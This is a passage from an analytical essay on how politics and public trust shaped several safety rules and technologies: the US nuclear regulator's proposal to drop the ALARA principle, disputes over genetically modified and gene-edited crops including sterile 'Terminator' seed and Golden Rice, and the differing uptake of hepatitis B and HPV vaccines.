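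The Commission reports that the amounts plant operators are willing to spend per person-rem vary widely and generally far exceed its own figure. An operator who fears a penalty may take every available step to reduce doses, since no inspector will punish excessive caution. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, complains that ALARA has often come to mean minimising doses regardless of cost. Too much caution can also do harm. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives the example of a worker in full protective clothing and a respirator, for whom heat stress may be more dangerous than the radiation.

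### The executive order and the Commission's answer

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that his order described them as lacking a "sound scientific basis" and criticized the requirement that plants guard against radiation below natural levels. The added doses are small compared with natural ones, which the Environmental Protection Agency once estimated to carry a maximum lifetime risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 100. But people cannot avoid most natural radiation, whereas a company can choose how much to add.

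The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors and those of its contractors, acted first. Zhang reports that the department rewrote its rules in 2025 without public consultation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department removed ALARA in January 2026 and adopted no direct replacement.

The Commission published its own proposal on 1 July 2026. It rejected the scientific half of Trump's complaint, concluding that no alternative to the linear model had enough support and that the evidence did not justify a threshold below which radiation causes no cancer. It kept the standard dose limits but proposed to delete ALARA from its regulations, arguing that the principle was subjective, invited inconsistent enforcement and no longer had a sensible stopping point.

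A "graded approach", with set duties at set doses, would replace it. Employers would still have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who might receive more than 0.5 rem. Below the legal limit, they could decline any further protection that cost more than $5,200 per person-rem. The decision in the pump example would not change. The Commission says it wants to restore ALARA's original purpose, which is a fair description of the proposal's effect on workers' routine doses.

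Other parts of the proposal would allow higher doses. In Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026), chairman Ho Nieh is quoted as saying that "our radiation dose limits remain unchanged". That holds for the standard limits, but the Commission would make them easier to exceed:

- A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year if the total over five years stayed within 25 rem. Somebody who had received 1 rem in each of the previous four years would qualify for the full 10.
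- Plants could release enough radioactive material to give a hypothetical neighbour 25 millirem a year instead of 10, and could seek permission for more if reducing it was too expensive.
- Any licensee could apply for a higher public limit in a particular case, and the present ceiling of 500 millirem a year on such requests would go.

### The objections and the money

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long criticised the industry's safety record, called the proposal a surrender to political pressure. In UCS's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, welcomed the defence of the linear model but argued that the Commission would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". He told McDermott (2026), in *Nuclear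 regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*, that the Commission should improve ALARA instead of scrapping it, because it already allows trade-offs with cost.

Keeping the linear model while dropping ALARA is consistent in itself, because a person can believe that every dose carries some risk and still put a price on reducing it. But the Commission treats small public doses inconsistently, since it would require no analysis below 25 millirem a year. If 10,000 people each received 20 millirem a year, the total would be 200 person-rem, and at the Commission's own price, removing it would be worth up to about $1 million a year. The stakes are probably lower in practice. When the Environmental Protection Agency examined air emissions from 412 facilities, most gave nobody more than 1 millirem a year. The industry also says that it will keep holding doses down.

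The expected savings are small as well. The Commission estimates them at $9.53 million a year for industry, plus about $0.95 million for state and federal regulators. The industry's share is less than 0.03% of what the Vogtle expansion cost. If each person-rem of exposure is valued at $5,200, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel the combined savings. On the linear model, that increase would cause roughly one additional death a year. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that workers might also demand higher pay if they came to see their jobs as riskier. The Commission hopes for larger gains from new reactors, whose designers would know in advance how much protection was enough, but it has not estimated those gains.

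Politics explains the timing of the proposal better than new science or money does. In 2021 the Commission denied three petitions to abandon the linear model and remove ALARA, answering that ALARA required only reasonable measures. It still accepts that description, but the president has since issued his order, and the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* notes that Republican appointees now hold three of the five seats. Doubting a risk model because the precautions based on it are expensive also resembles solution aversion, although the Commission did not follow the order that far and kept the model.

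Views on the merits only partly depend on whether people support nuclear power. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why Modernization of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Radiation Protection Framework Requires Coordination* calls the review a legitimate opportunity to modernise. McGuire writes that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, supports keeping the linear model but has concerns about other parts. Katy Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, agrees that clearer rules would help, but had expected the Commission to define "reasonable" and keep the ALARA principle. Higley suggests that without ALARA the United States may need to adopt the international recommendation for workers, an average of 2 rem a year. Former Environmental Protection Agency officials, in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming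 and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), want the Commission to start again or abandon the effort.

The rule was not final when public comment closed on 31 August 2026. Four days earlier, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) had described the change as still in preparation. Trump's order set a deadline of November 2026 for final rules, but the Commission had already postponed the draft several times. Existing plants could keep their radiation programmes even after a final rule, so any rise in doses would depend on how many plants relaxed theirs.

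## Genetically modified crops: European rules, Golden Rice and sterile seeds

Distrust of large companies was more central to the dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops than to opposition to nuclear power, where it was one of several reasons. A genetically modified organism (GMO) is one whose genes scientists have altered directly, often by inserting a gene from another species. The first widely grown GM crops either tolerated a weedkiller or made their own insecticide, and a handful of multinational companies sold them. Many opponents associated the crops with those companies and with a globalised food trade, whichever party was in power. The same association later counted against sterile seeds and Golden Rice, a crop meant to prevent blindness.

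### How Europe stopped approving crops

Europeans did not reject genetically modified food at first. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well. A month later the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it discredited the officials who vouched for food. That autumn American ships brought in soybeans that included a weedkiller-tolerant variety from the American company Monsanto. Exporters had mixed this variety with ordinary beans, so shoppers could not tell which products contained it.

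In early 1997 the European Commission approved an insect-resistant maize although most member governments objected, and Austria and Luxembourg promptly banned it. Environmental groups, consumer groups and small farmers campaigned together. José Bové, a French sheep farmer and a founder of the farmers' union Confédération Paysanne, destroyed modified plants and in August 1999 helped to dismantle a half-built McDonald's. He saw both acts as protests against an industrial food system run from abroad. By then British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products, including the tomato purée.

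The European Union (EU) stopped approving genetically modified crops after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified ingredients. No law imposed this halt, but the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged it at the World Trade Organization, where a panel found in 2006 that it had caused undue delay in approvals.

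The EU adopted a new directive on 12 March 2001. It required a separate environmental risk assessment for each modified organism, public consultation, monitoring after release and consents that expired after ten years at most. Further laws in 2003 required a label on food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient came from modified crops. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a type of sweetcorn, for import only.

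The crops' merits explain the halt better than a wish to protect European industry from American competition. Novartis, a Swiss company, had developed the maize approved in 1997, and other European firms also lost a market. The early crops offered shoppers no benefit, so they had little reason to accept even a small or doubtful risk. But European farmers still feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported modified soya a year, and meat, milk and eggs from those animals need no label. Opposition has reduced use mainly where shoppers could see a label or neighbours could see the crop in a field.

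Since 2015 a member state has also been able to prohibit the cultivation of an approved crop without showing that it is dangerous. The government asks the company to exclude the country's territory from the authorisation, and the exclusion takes effect if the company does not object. Seventeen countries used the procedure for their whole territory in 2015. In a case about Italy's ban, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) relied on the company's tacit consent and gave EU lawmakers broad discretion over a subject with "political, economic and social repercussions".

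### American opinion and moral opposition

There is hardly any left-right gap among the American public over genetically modified food. In a 2016 Pew survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said that genetically modified foods were worse for people's health than other foods. Cultural cognition theory would predict a wider gap, because it holds that egalitarians are inclined to suspect industry. The parties are much further apart on climate change.

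Many Americans do oppose genetic modification, though. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, surveyed US residents who matched the population in sex, age and income, and found that 64% were opposed. Among these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits, or about 45% of everyone surveyed. These absolute opponents were more easily disgusted in general, and more disgusted by the thought of eating modified food, than other respondents. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after the researchers controlled for how people weighed risks against benefits.

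Scott and colleagues infer that evidence about risk will not move many opponents. That inference may be too strong, because people who are told to suppose the risks are minor may not believe it. Someone who thinks companies hide the dangers could choose absolute prohibition out of caution. Disgust and distrust of companies are also hard to separate in a single survey, since each could strengthen the other.

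Americans' diets hardly reflect these answers. More than 90% of the country's maize and soybeans are modified varieties, and much processed food contains them. Widespread disapproval produced no national restriction because neither party took up the cause. In 2016 Congress did require companies to disclose modified ingredients, but under the unfamiliar word "bioengineered". Party coding can block a safeguard, but a party that takes up a grievance can also get it written into law.

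### How a plant can make sterile seed

One worry about modified crops was that their genes would escape. Pollen can carry a gene for weedkiller tolerance to a neighbour's field or a wild relative, and nobody can then recall it. In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton seed company, received a patent on a method that could have prevented this. Its purpose was mainly commercial, to stop farmers from replanting seed from their harvest instead of buying more. The Rural Advancement Foundation International, a Canadian campaign group, named it "Terminator".

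The method adds three genes to a plant, and a chemical treatment sets them off in order:

1. The first gene makes a toxin that kills plant cells. Its promoter, the stretch of DNA that turns a gene on, works only when a seed is nearly ripe. A blocking piece of DNA between the promoter and the gene keeps the gene silent.
2. The second gene makes an enzyme that can cut out the blocking piece.
3. The third gene makes a repressor, a protein that keeps the second gene off. While the repressor works, the plants breed normally and the company can multiply its seed.
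4. Before selling the seed, the company soaks it in the antibiotic tetracycline, which disables the repressor. The enzyme then appears and removes the blocking piece.
5. The farmer sows the seed and gets a normal crop, because the toxin's promoter is still inactive. As the new seeds ripen, the promoter turns on and the toxin kills the embryos inside them. By then the seeds have stored their oil and starch, so the farmer can sell or eat them but cannot grow them.

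Pollen from such a crop carries the unblocked toxin gene. If it fertilises a plant in a neighbouring field, the resulting seed dies too, so the modified genes spread no further. This containment harms neighbours who save seed, because some of their seed won't sprout.

Containment also requires the switch to work almost every time. The tetracycline has to reach the embryo in every seed, the enzyme has to cut cleanly, and the plant must not silence the toxin gene, as plants sometimes do with inserted genes. If the switch worked 99% of the time, a field of a million plants would still contain 10,000 with fertile pollen and seed. That could be enough for an escaped gene to establish itself, but it would barely affect the company's sales, since no farmer can live off a crop in which only one seed in a hundred germinates. The technology could therefore have protected revenue long before it was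 reliable enough to protect the environment.

### Why farmers objected

A smallholder who harvests two tonnes of wheat from a hectare might set aside 100 kilograms, a twentieth of the crop, to sow the next year. Saving seed takes no cash, whereas buying it takes money at planting time, when poor households have the least, and after a failed harvest they may have none. Campaigners estimated that 1.4 billion people depended on seed saved by farmers. Many farmers also swap seed with neighbours or plant grain from the market, so they could have sown sterile seed without knowing until nothing came up.

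Defenders of the technology answered that nobody had to buy the seed, and that farmers had bought hybrid maize every year for decades because its saved seed yields poorly. They added that companies had neglected crops such as wheat because they could not recover the cost of improving seed that farmers buy only once. The comparison with hybrids is only partly fair, because a hybrid gives farmers a larger harvest in return for the annual purchase, while sterility in itself gives them nothing. Farmers are also less free to refuse the seed if a few companies own most of the good varieties, and Monsanto was then buying seed companies and had agreed to take over Delta and Pine Land. A patent expires after about 20 years and a court can refuse to enforce it, but neither limit applies to sterility.

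People could raise that objection without opposing genetic modification. Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which had paid for much research on modified rice, urged Monsanto's board in June 1999 to give up sterile seed. On 4 October Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, publicly committed in a letter to Conway not to commercialise it. In May 2000 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, met in Nairobi. They cited a lack of reliable data and recommended that governments not approve field tests of such technologies until scientific data could justify them, or commercial use without strict assessment. The recommendation is not binding, but the parties reaffirmed it in 2006. India and Brazil passed their own prohibitions, and no company has sold the seed.

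Here the commercial association and the merits both gave reasons to oppose the technology, so it is hard to say how much the association added. Transcontainer, a European research project, offers a partial test. Between 2006 and 2009 it used public money to study reversible sterility as a way to contain modified genes, not to earn revenue for a seed company. The same campaigners, by then called the ETC Group, attacked it as a return of Terminator. They had an argument, since farmers might have to buy a chemical to restore fertility. But they also opposed containment research itself, although escaping genes were among their main complaints about modified crops.

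Monsanto gave up sterile seed but still used contracts and patents to stop farmers from replanting. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the company against an Indiana farmer who had grown soybeans from grain he bought at a local elevator.

### Golden Rice and the Philippine courts

Golden Rice seems to avoid these objections. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, scientists at European universities, announced it in 2000. They had added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that lack of the vitamin blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, about half of whom die within twelve months. Syngenta, a Swiss company, improved the rice and licensed it for humanitarian use. Farmers who earn less than $10,000 a year from it pay no royalty and may save their seed. The Philippine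 Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, is developing it in the Philippines with the non-profit International Rice Research Institute.

Opposition explains only part of the long delay before Golden Rice was approved. An early line grew poorly in field trials, and breeders had to start again with another. PhilRice applied for field trials and for food use in February 2017, and regulators granted permits for both in 2019. They approved commercial growing on 21 July 2021. According to PhilRice, the Philippines was the first country to do so.

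In October 2022, Greenpeace, the farmers' and scientists' network MASIPAG and other groups asked the Philippine Supreme Court for a writ of *kalikasan* ("nature"), a remedy for environmental damage that threatens people in two or more cities or provinces. The Supreme Court passed the case to the Court of Appeals. According to the decision of 17 April 2024 (Philippine Court of Appeals, 2024), the petitioners argued that regulators had ignored their objections and made no independent assessment, that scientists disagreed about safety, and that the countries that had approved Golden Rice as food did not generally grow or eat it. During the permit process, objectors had also cited an Indian study which found that the beta-carotene degraded quickly in storage.

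The government replied that several agencies and outside scientists had found the rice as safe as ordinary rice. Rice mostly pollinates itself, and farmers would grow this variety in irrigated lowlands, far from the highland heirloom varieties. The new variety could supply 30% to 50% of a person's daily vitamin A requirement. Two municipal councils had held hearings and backed the trials.

The court revoked the growing permit because the biosafety committee that endorsed the trial had no member sitting as an elected local official, which the rules required for every trial. In 2017 the committee, for the province of Isabela, had five members. One was an elected village councillor, but the application listed her as president of a federation of rural clubs. PhilRice asked to add an official on 28 May 2019, eight days after the trial permit was issued and before the trial began. The judges held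 that "mere substantial compliance" was not enough, given the possible risks, and that an invalid trial could not support a growing permit. Citing the precautionary principle, they halted the rice until agencies submitted proof of safety and of compliance with the law. They also stopped a pest-resistant eggplant that a public university had developed.

The requirement for an elected official grew out of an earlier case. In December 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the previous rules after a challenge to field trials of the eggplant, partly because those rules gave the public too little say. The government put the requirement in its new rules, and the court then set aside its own decision as moot. Campaigners had therefore helped bring about the procedure on which they later won. Public participation is a reasonable aim and a government should follow its own rules, but ordinary new rice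 varieties face no such committee, and few would attract opponents willing to search seven years of paperwork for a defect.

Public ownership did not remove the association with corporations. Greenpeace accused the agriculture department of aiding foreign corporations at the expense of Filipinos' food sovereignty. According to NAST PHL's *766 more national scientists academicians and top scientists signed the National Academy* (2024), the country's science academy instead complained that the ruling needlessly delayed overdue innovations. Supporters have sometimes strengthened the corporate association. In September 2025 ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology, and the seed company Bayer held a workshop on such cases for judges, academics and regulators. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a second workshop, held with the trade association CropLife Philippines.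 Representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals were among the guests.

In late 2024, PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling (Arcalas, *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged*, 2024). The court was still reviewing the case in December 2025 (Manila Bulletin, *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo*, 2025). Other modified crops have fared better. The April ruling had frozen all new applications, but in August 2024 the Court of Appeals limited it to Golden Rice and the eggplant, the Inquirer reported. In April 2026, regulators approved a modified rice with extra iron and zinc for commercial growing. Like Golden Rice, it is meant to improve poor people's diets, but Golden Rice had been a symbol for both sides for 25 years.

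The harm from the delay is uncertain, because nobody has shown how much Golden Rice reduces vitamin A deficiency when a whole population eats it. Critics prefer vitamin capsules, fortified food and more varied diets, all of which work where governments provide them. Those remedies do not require a ban on the rice, though, and they often do not reach the poorest families.

### Gene editing under a new name

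Older methods insert a gene at a more or less random place in the plant's DNA. Gene editing changes the DNA at a chosen spot and need not leave any foreign DNA behind. The best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) recalls a comparison of CRISPR to a surgeon's scalpel and of the older methods to a blacksmith's hammer.

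The 2001 directive exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders cause mutations with radiation or chemicals and keep the useful ones. Confédération Paysanne, Bové's union, and other groups asked the French courts whether that exemption covered the new techniques, and the French courts referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. On 25 July 2018, the Court ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needed full GMO approval, while a plant with many random changes from radiation needed none. The ruling was a defensible reading of the directive, whose preamble tied the exemption to long safe use, but the difference in treatment was harder to justify by the risks involved.

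In July 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law for plants made with "new genomic techniques", a name that leaves out the word "modified". The law covers targeted mutations and genes transferred between plants that could cross naturally. Category 1 is for plants with only changes of a number and type that conventional breeding could have produced, and category 2 is for all other plants the law covers. The table draws on the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) and on governments' statements in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026).

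| Rule | Category 2 | Category 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before sale | Yes | No, only a check that the plant qualifies |
| Label on food | Yes | No |
| Label on seed | Yes | Yes |
| Country may ban growing | Yes | No |
| Use in organic farming | Banned | Banned |

The Council, in which national governments vote, adopted the text on 21 April 2026. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. Parliament approved it on 17 June. According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and until then edited plants remain under the old GMO rules.

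Relabelling accounts for only part of this success, because the new techniques also differ from the old ones. If a laboratory can't tell an edited plant from a conventional one, a rule that treats them differently is hard to justify or enforce. Farmers had also changed sides. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farm organisations and co-operatives, called the vote a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*.

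Even so, the old associations shaped the law. A plant that tolerates a weedkiller or makes a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the edit. Legislators had environmental reasons to exclude weedkiller tolerance, which can encourage spraying, but an insecticidal trait can reduce spraying. The two exclusions cover the traits that made Monsanto's crops notorious. Worries about corporate control also carried over. Austria objected that patents could drive small plant breeders out of the market, and the Commission promised to monitor that. The final law also keeps farmers' right to save and replant seed, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026).

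Committed opponents have rejected the new name. *Review 606*, from the British campaign site GMWatch, calls the plants "new GMOs" and links the industry's progress to Brexit and the rise of the far right. SAFE (2026), a European consumer group, argues that the 2018 ruling still makes all of them GMOs, and it supports Slovakia's lawsuit to annul the law. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that the EU courts registered the Slovak case in September 2026, along with one by German organic breeders. Opposition still comes from both left and right, as Slovakia's left-wing populist government and Croatia's conservative one both voted against the law.

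England, which loosened its rules earlier under the name "precision breeding", also faces a lawsuit. Case (2026) reported in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* that the challenge would return to the High Court in November and could force changes. The new names have helped governments to enact separate rules, while crops under the old name remain as restricted as before. It is harder to predict whether shoppers will accept the edited plants. Category 1 food will carry no label in the EU, so shoppers may buy it without knowing that it is edited, and sales may not show whether they accept it.

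## Hepatitis B and HPV vaccines: two routes into use

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV mainly in the cervix. During the 1990s most American states began to require hepatitis B vaccination for school, and few people objected. After the HPV vaccine arrived in 2006, nearly every state that considered a similar requirement rejected it. Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, argues that the HPV vaccine became politically coded because of how Americans first heard about it, and that its maker could have avoided this. The two vaccines make a nearly ideal comparison because they are similar safeguards with different coding, but they also differ in other ways.

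### Health boards and legislatures

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed the first hepatitis B vaccine in 1981. Doctors at first offered it mainly to people at high risk, which did little to reduce infections. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended it for all infants, on the advice of its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). State health boards then added it to their lists of vaccines required for school. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) explains that legislatures had long since delegated this power to the boards, so interest groups had little to campaign about. The chapter wrongly dates the vaccine's approval to the late 1990s, which makes the hepatitis B and HPV cases look closer in time than they were.

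The HPV vaccine, Gardasil, took a different course. Its manufacturer, Merck, obtained a fast-track review, which the FDA reserves for treatments of serious diseases. Cervical cancer qualified, so the first approval, in June 2006, covered only girls and women. That month, the CDC's advisers recommended the vaccine for girls aged 11 and 12, because it does not help anyone who has already caught the virus. Merck also paid for a national campaign to make the vaccine compulsory for school, in partnership with Women in Government, an organisation of female state legislators. Kahan and Landrum describe the group as well known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Merck stood to gain from moving quickly because GlaxoSmithKline was seeking approval for a rival vaccine.

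In 2007 legislators in 24 states and Washington, D.C., introduced bills to require the HPV vaccine. Only Virginia, where Merck had agreed to open a factory, and Washington, D.C., enacted requirements, and both allowed broad exemptions. New Mexico's legislature passed a bill, but the state's Democratic governor vetoed it.

On 2 February 2007 Governor Rick Perry, the Republican who had backed wind power two years earlier, made Texas the first state to order that girls entering sixth grade have the HPV vaccine unless their parents opted out. Reporters soon found that Merck had contributed to his re-election campaign. Kahan and Landrum call the contributions large, although news reports put Merck's donation during that campaign at $6,000. Merck stopped lobbying for mandates later that month. The Texas legislature overturned the order by 135 votes to 2 in the House and 30 to 1 in the Senate, before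 any girl had received a dose under it. Votes that lopsided can't have followed party lines. Many legislators objected to Perry bypassing them, whatever they thought of the vaccine.

Rhode Island required the HPV vaccine from 2015 and Hawaii from 2020, both through their health departments. Rhode Island's success fits Kahan's argument, but the state already had the country's highest uptake among girls, so it needed a requirement less than any other state.

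### Uptake of the two vaccines

The table uses figures from the CDC's national immunisation surveys. The last column gives uptake of the meningococcal vaccine in the same year as the HPV figure. Doctors offer the two vaccines at the same age.

| Years after recommendation | Hepatitis B, three doses, children aged about 2 | HPV, first dose, girls aged 13–17 | Meningococcal, first dose, ages 13–17 |
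|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% (1993) | 37% (2008) | 42% |
| 3 | 37% (1994) | 44% (2009) | 54% |
| 4 | 68% (1995) | 49% (2010) | 63% |
| 5 | 82% (1996) | 53% (2011) | 71% |
| 6 | 84% (1997) | 54% (2012) | 74% |
| 9 | 90% (2000) | 63% (2015) | 81% |

HPV vaccination started faster, although a first dose is easier to achieve than three. It then slowed while hepatitis B vaccination kept rising. Kahan contrasts 90% coverage for hepatitis B with completed HPV vaccination of 33% among girls and 7% among boys. The figure for boys is a poor comparison because the CDC had recommended routine vaccination for them only since late 2011. HPV vaccination has since closed much of the gap. By 2024, 78% of American teenagers of both sexes had received at least one dose, and mandates had contributed hardly anything to the increase.

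### An experiment on who makes the argument

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008; final version 2010), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn’t, and Why?*, tested how cultural values affect opinions of the vaccine. They surveyed 1,538 American adults in April and August 2007, soon after the Texas dispute. Of these, 254 gave their opinions without reading any arguments, while 252 first read a short argument for universal vaccination of girls and one against it. The remaining 1,032 read the same two arguments, each attributed to a fictional professor.

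A photograph and a list of invented books suggested each professor's values. One had written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. All four were white men, so that race and sex would not affect the comparison. The researchers matched the professors with the arguments at random. Participants then answered seven questions, and the researchers combined the answers into a four-point scale from low to high perceived risk. The table shows estimates for the same two opposed groups as in the geoengineering experiment.

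| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Hierarchical individualist opposes vaccination, egalitarian communitarian supports it | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Each professor equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Hierarchical individualist supports vaccination, egalitarian communitarian opposes it | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

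The groups disagreed more after reading balanced arguments, and more still when the arguments came from professors taking the sides people expected of them. When the professors swapped sides, the gap almost disappeared. But Kahan and colleagues advise against staging such reversals, because people who suspect manipulation may trust the message less. They cite Perry's order, which at first looked like an unexpected endorsement from a conservative and later like a favour to a donor. They prefer a debate with people of varied values on both sides.

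However, the two groups agreed at a much higher level of worry. Even with the professors' positions reversed, both groups scored 0.55 points higher than people who had read no arguments. This comparison is rough because the researchers surveyed the two sets of people four months apart, but arguments shown without authors in the April survey had a similar effect, raising the average score from 2.31 to 2.81. Party sponsors barely changed overall support for carbon pricing, but here a public debate over safety made nearly everyone warier. Supporters of a vaccine therefore have a reason to avoid such a debate even if they could choose the speakers.

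The experiment cannot show, as Kahan says it does, that all groups would have trusted expert advice if they had seen no sign of conflict. No participant read a unanimous recommendation, since even those who read no arguments learned that some public health experts favoured universal vaccination and others opposed it. The experiment also measured opinions of risk rather than the decisions parents make about their own children with a doctor present.

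### Age, doses, price and sex

Kahan and Landrum describe both as adolescent vaccines, but American doctors have mostly given the hepatitis B vaccine to babies. Babies see a doctor several times in their first year, so its three doses need few extra visits. Adolescents see doctors much less often, and the HPV vaccine also required three doses until 2016. But in the late 1990s many states required older children to catch up on hepatitis B vaccination without a fight like the one over HPV, so age alone did not make a mandate controversial.

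The meningococcal vaccine is a better comparison, because it is given at the same age as the HPV vaccine and cost nearly as much per dose. Counting only first doses also rules out the effect of repeat visits. By 2012 the HPV vaccine was still 20 percentage points behind. Some states required the meningococcal vaccine, which explains part of the difference, but price and age can't explain much of the rest. But the gap was only 5 points in 2008, and it widened long after the mandate campaign had collapsed. If the news of 2007 had been the main cause, we would expect a large gap from the start.

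Sex is the hardest factor to separate from politics. Hepatitis B spreads through blood and from mother to child at birth as well as through sex, so a paediatrician can recommend the vaccine without mentioning sex. Parents deciding whether to vaccinate an 11-year-old girl against HPV can hardly avoid the subject. Kahan and Landrum quote headlines such as "The Slut Shot", and a vaccine only for girls made such headlines more likely. But when the CDC asked parents in 2013 why they didn't intend to vaccinate their daughters, only about one in nine said that the girl was not sexually active. Knowing too little, seeing no need, worrying about safety and having no recommendation from a doctor were each slightly more common reasons.

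Kahan and Landrum have better evidence that politics blocked the HPV vaccine mandates than that it reduced vaccination. Groups on the religious right had said publicly that they would not oppose the vaccine if it remained voluntary. The timing also gave people without religious objections a reason to resist the mandates. The bills came within a year of the vaccine's approval, and its manufacturer had withdrawn the painkiller Vioxx over heart risks in 2004. Most hepatitis B requirements, by contrast, covered a vaccine that had been in use for a decade or more.

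Kahan thinks Merck should have accepted the ordinary review, which would have led to approval for both sexes about three years later. By 2009 more than four million American girls aged 13 to 17 had received a first dose, and some of them would have caught HPV if they had had to wait. Merck's lobbying for mandates is harder to defend than its pursuit of early approval, since the company could have taken the early approval and left the mandates to health boards.

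### Vaccination in schools abroad

England began offering the HPV vaccine in schools in September 2008 to girls aged 12 and 13. It was free and voluntary, and parents signed a consent form. About 80% of the first year group received all three doses, and uptake later rose above 85%. Some religious institutions objected in England as well, and Kahan and Landrum cite a 2008 BBC report about a school in the Manchester area that refused to take part. Australia had started a similar programme in 2007 and vaccinated more than 70%. A vaccine can therefore reach high uptake even if it raises the subject of adolescent sex and requires three doses.

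School programmes remove the price, the extra visits and the need for a mandate all at once, so it is impossible to tell from them which of these mattered most in the United States. School programmes are also not essential, since Denmark vaccinated most girls through family doctors in the early years of its programme. France also relied on doctors but reached only about a quarter of girls.

High uptake of the HPV vaccine did not always last. In Ireland it fell from about 87% to about 50% in two years after parents blamed the vaccine for chronic fatigue, although it later recovered. Japan stopped actively recommending the vaccine in 2013 after reports of chronic pain, and uptake fell from about 70% to less than 1%. Neither drop followed a conflict between political parties. Similarly, France suspended hepatitis B vaccination in schools in 1998 because of a feared link with multiple sclerosis,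 which most later studies did not find.

### The birth dose after December 2025

In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, replaced all 17 members of the ACIP. On 5 December the new panel voted 8 to 3 to end the recommendation that every newborn receive the hepatitis B vaccine. According to CDC's *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine for Infants* (2025), if the mother had tested negative, parents would decide with a doctor whether to vaccinate, and infants who skipped the birth dose would wait until at least two months of age for their first dose. The advice for infants of infected or untested mothers did not change.

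The panel's chair, Kirk Milhoan, said the vote gave doctors and patients freedom while keeping the vaccine paid for, according to Bloomberg Law's *CDC Panel Reverses Call to Give Newborns Hepatitis B Shot*. The American Medical Association called the decision "reckless". The new policy had precedent, since several European countries with little hepatitis B, including Britain, also reserve the birth dose for infants at higher risk. Its safety depends on finding infected mothers. The CDC argued that prenatal screening is highly reliable, but Nina Masters, a researcher at the health data company Truveta, said in Chatlani's (2026) *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply* that some mothers go untested and that the birth dose is a safety net.

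*Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccination Falls to 65.6% in US Infants* (Hillenbrand, 2026) describes a study by Masters and colleagues of the records of 1,338,961 infants. About one pregnancy in ten had no recorded hepatitis B test. If untested mothers are infected as often as tested ones, more than 640 infants a year are born to mothers with undetected infections. The panel still formally recommended the vaccine for those infants, but a hospital that stops vaccinating routinely may miss them. Coverage fell even among infants of mothers known to be infected, from at least 97% in 2025 to 93.9% in the first half of 2026.

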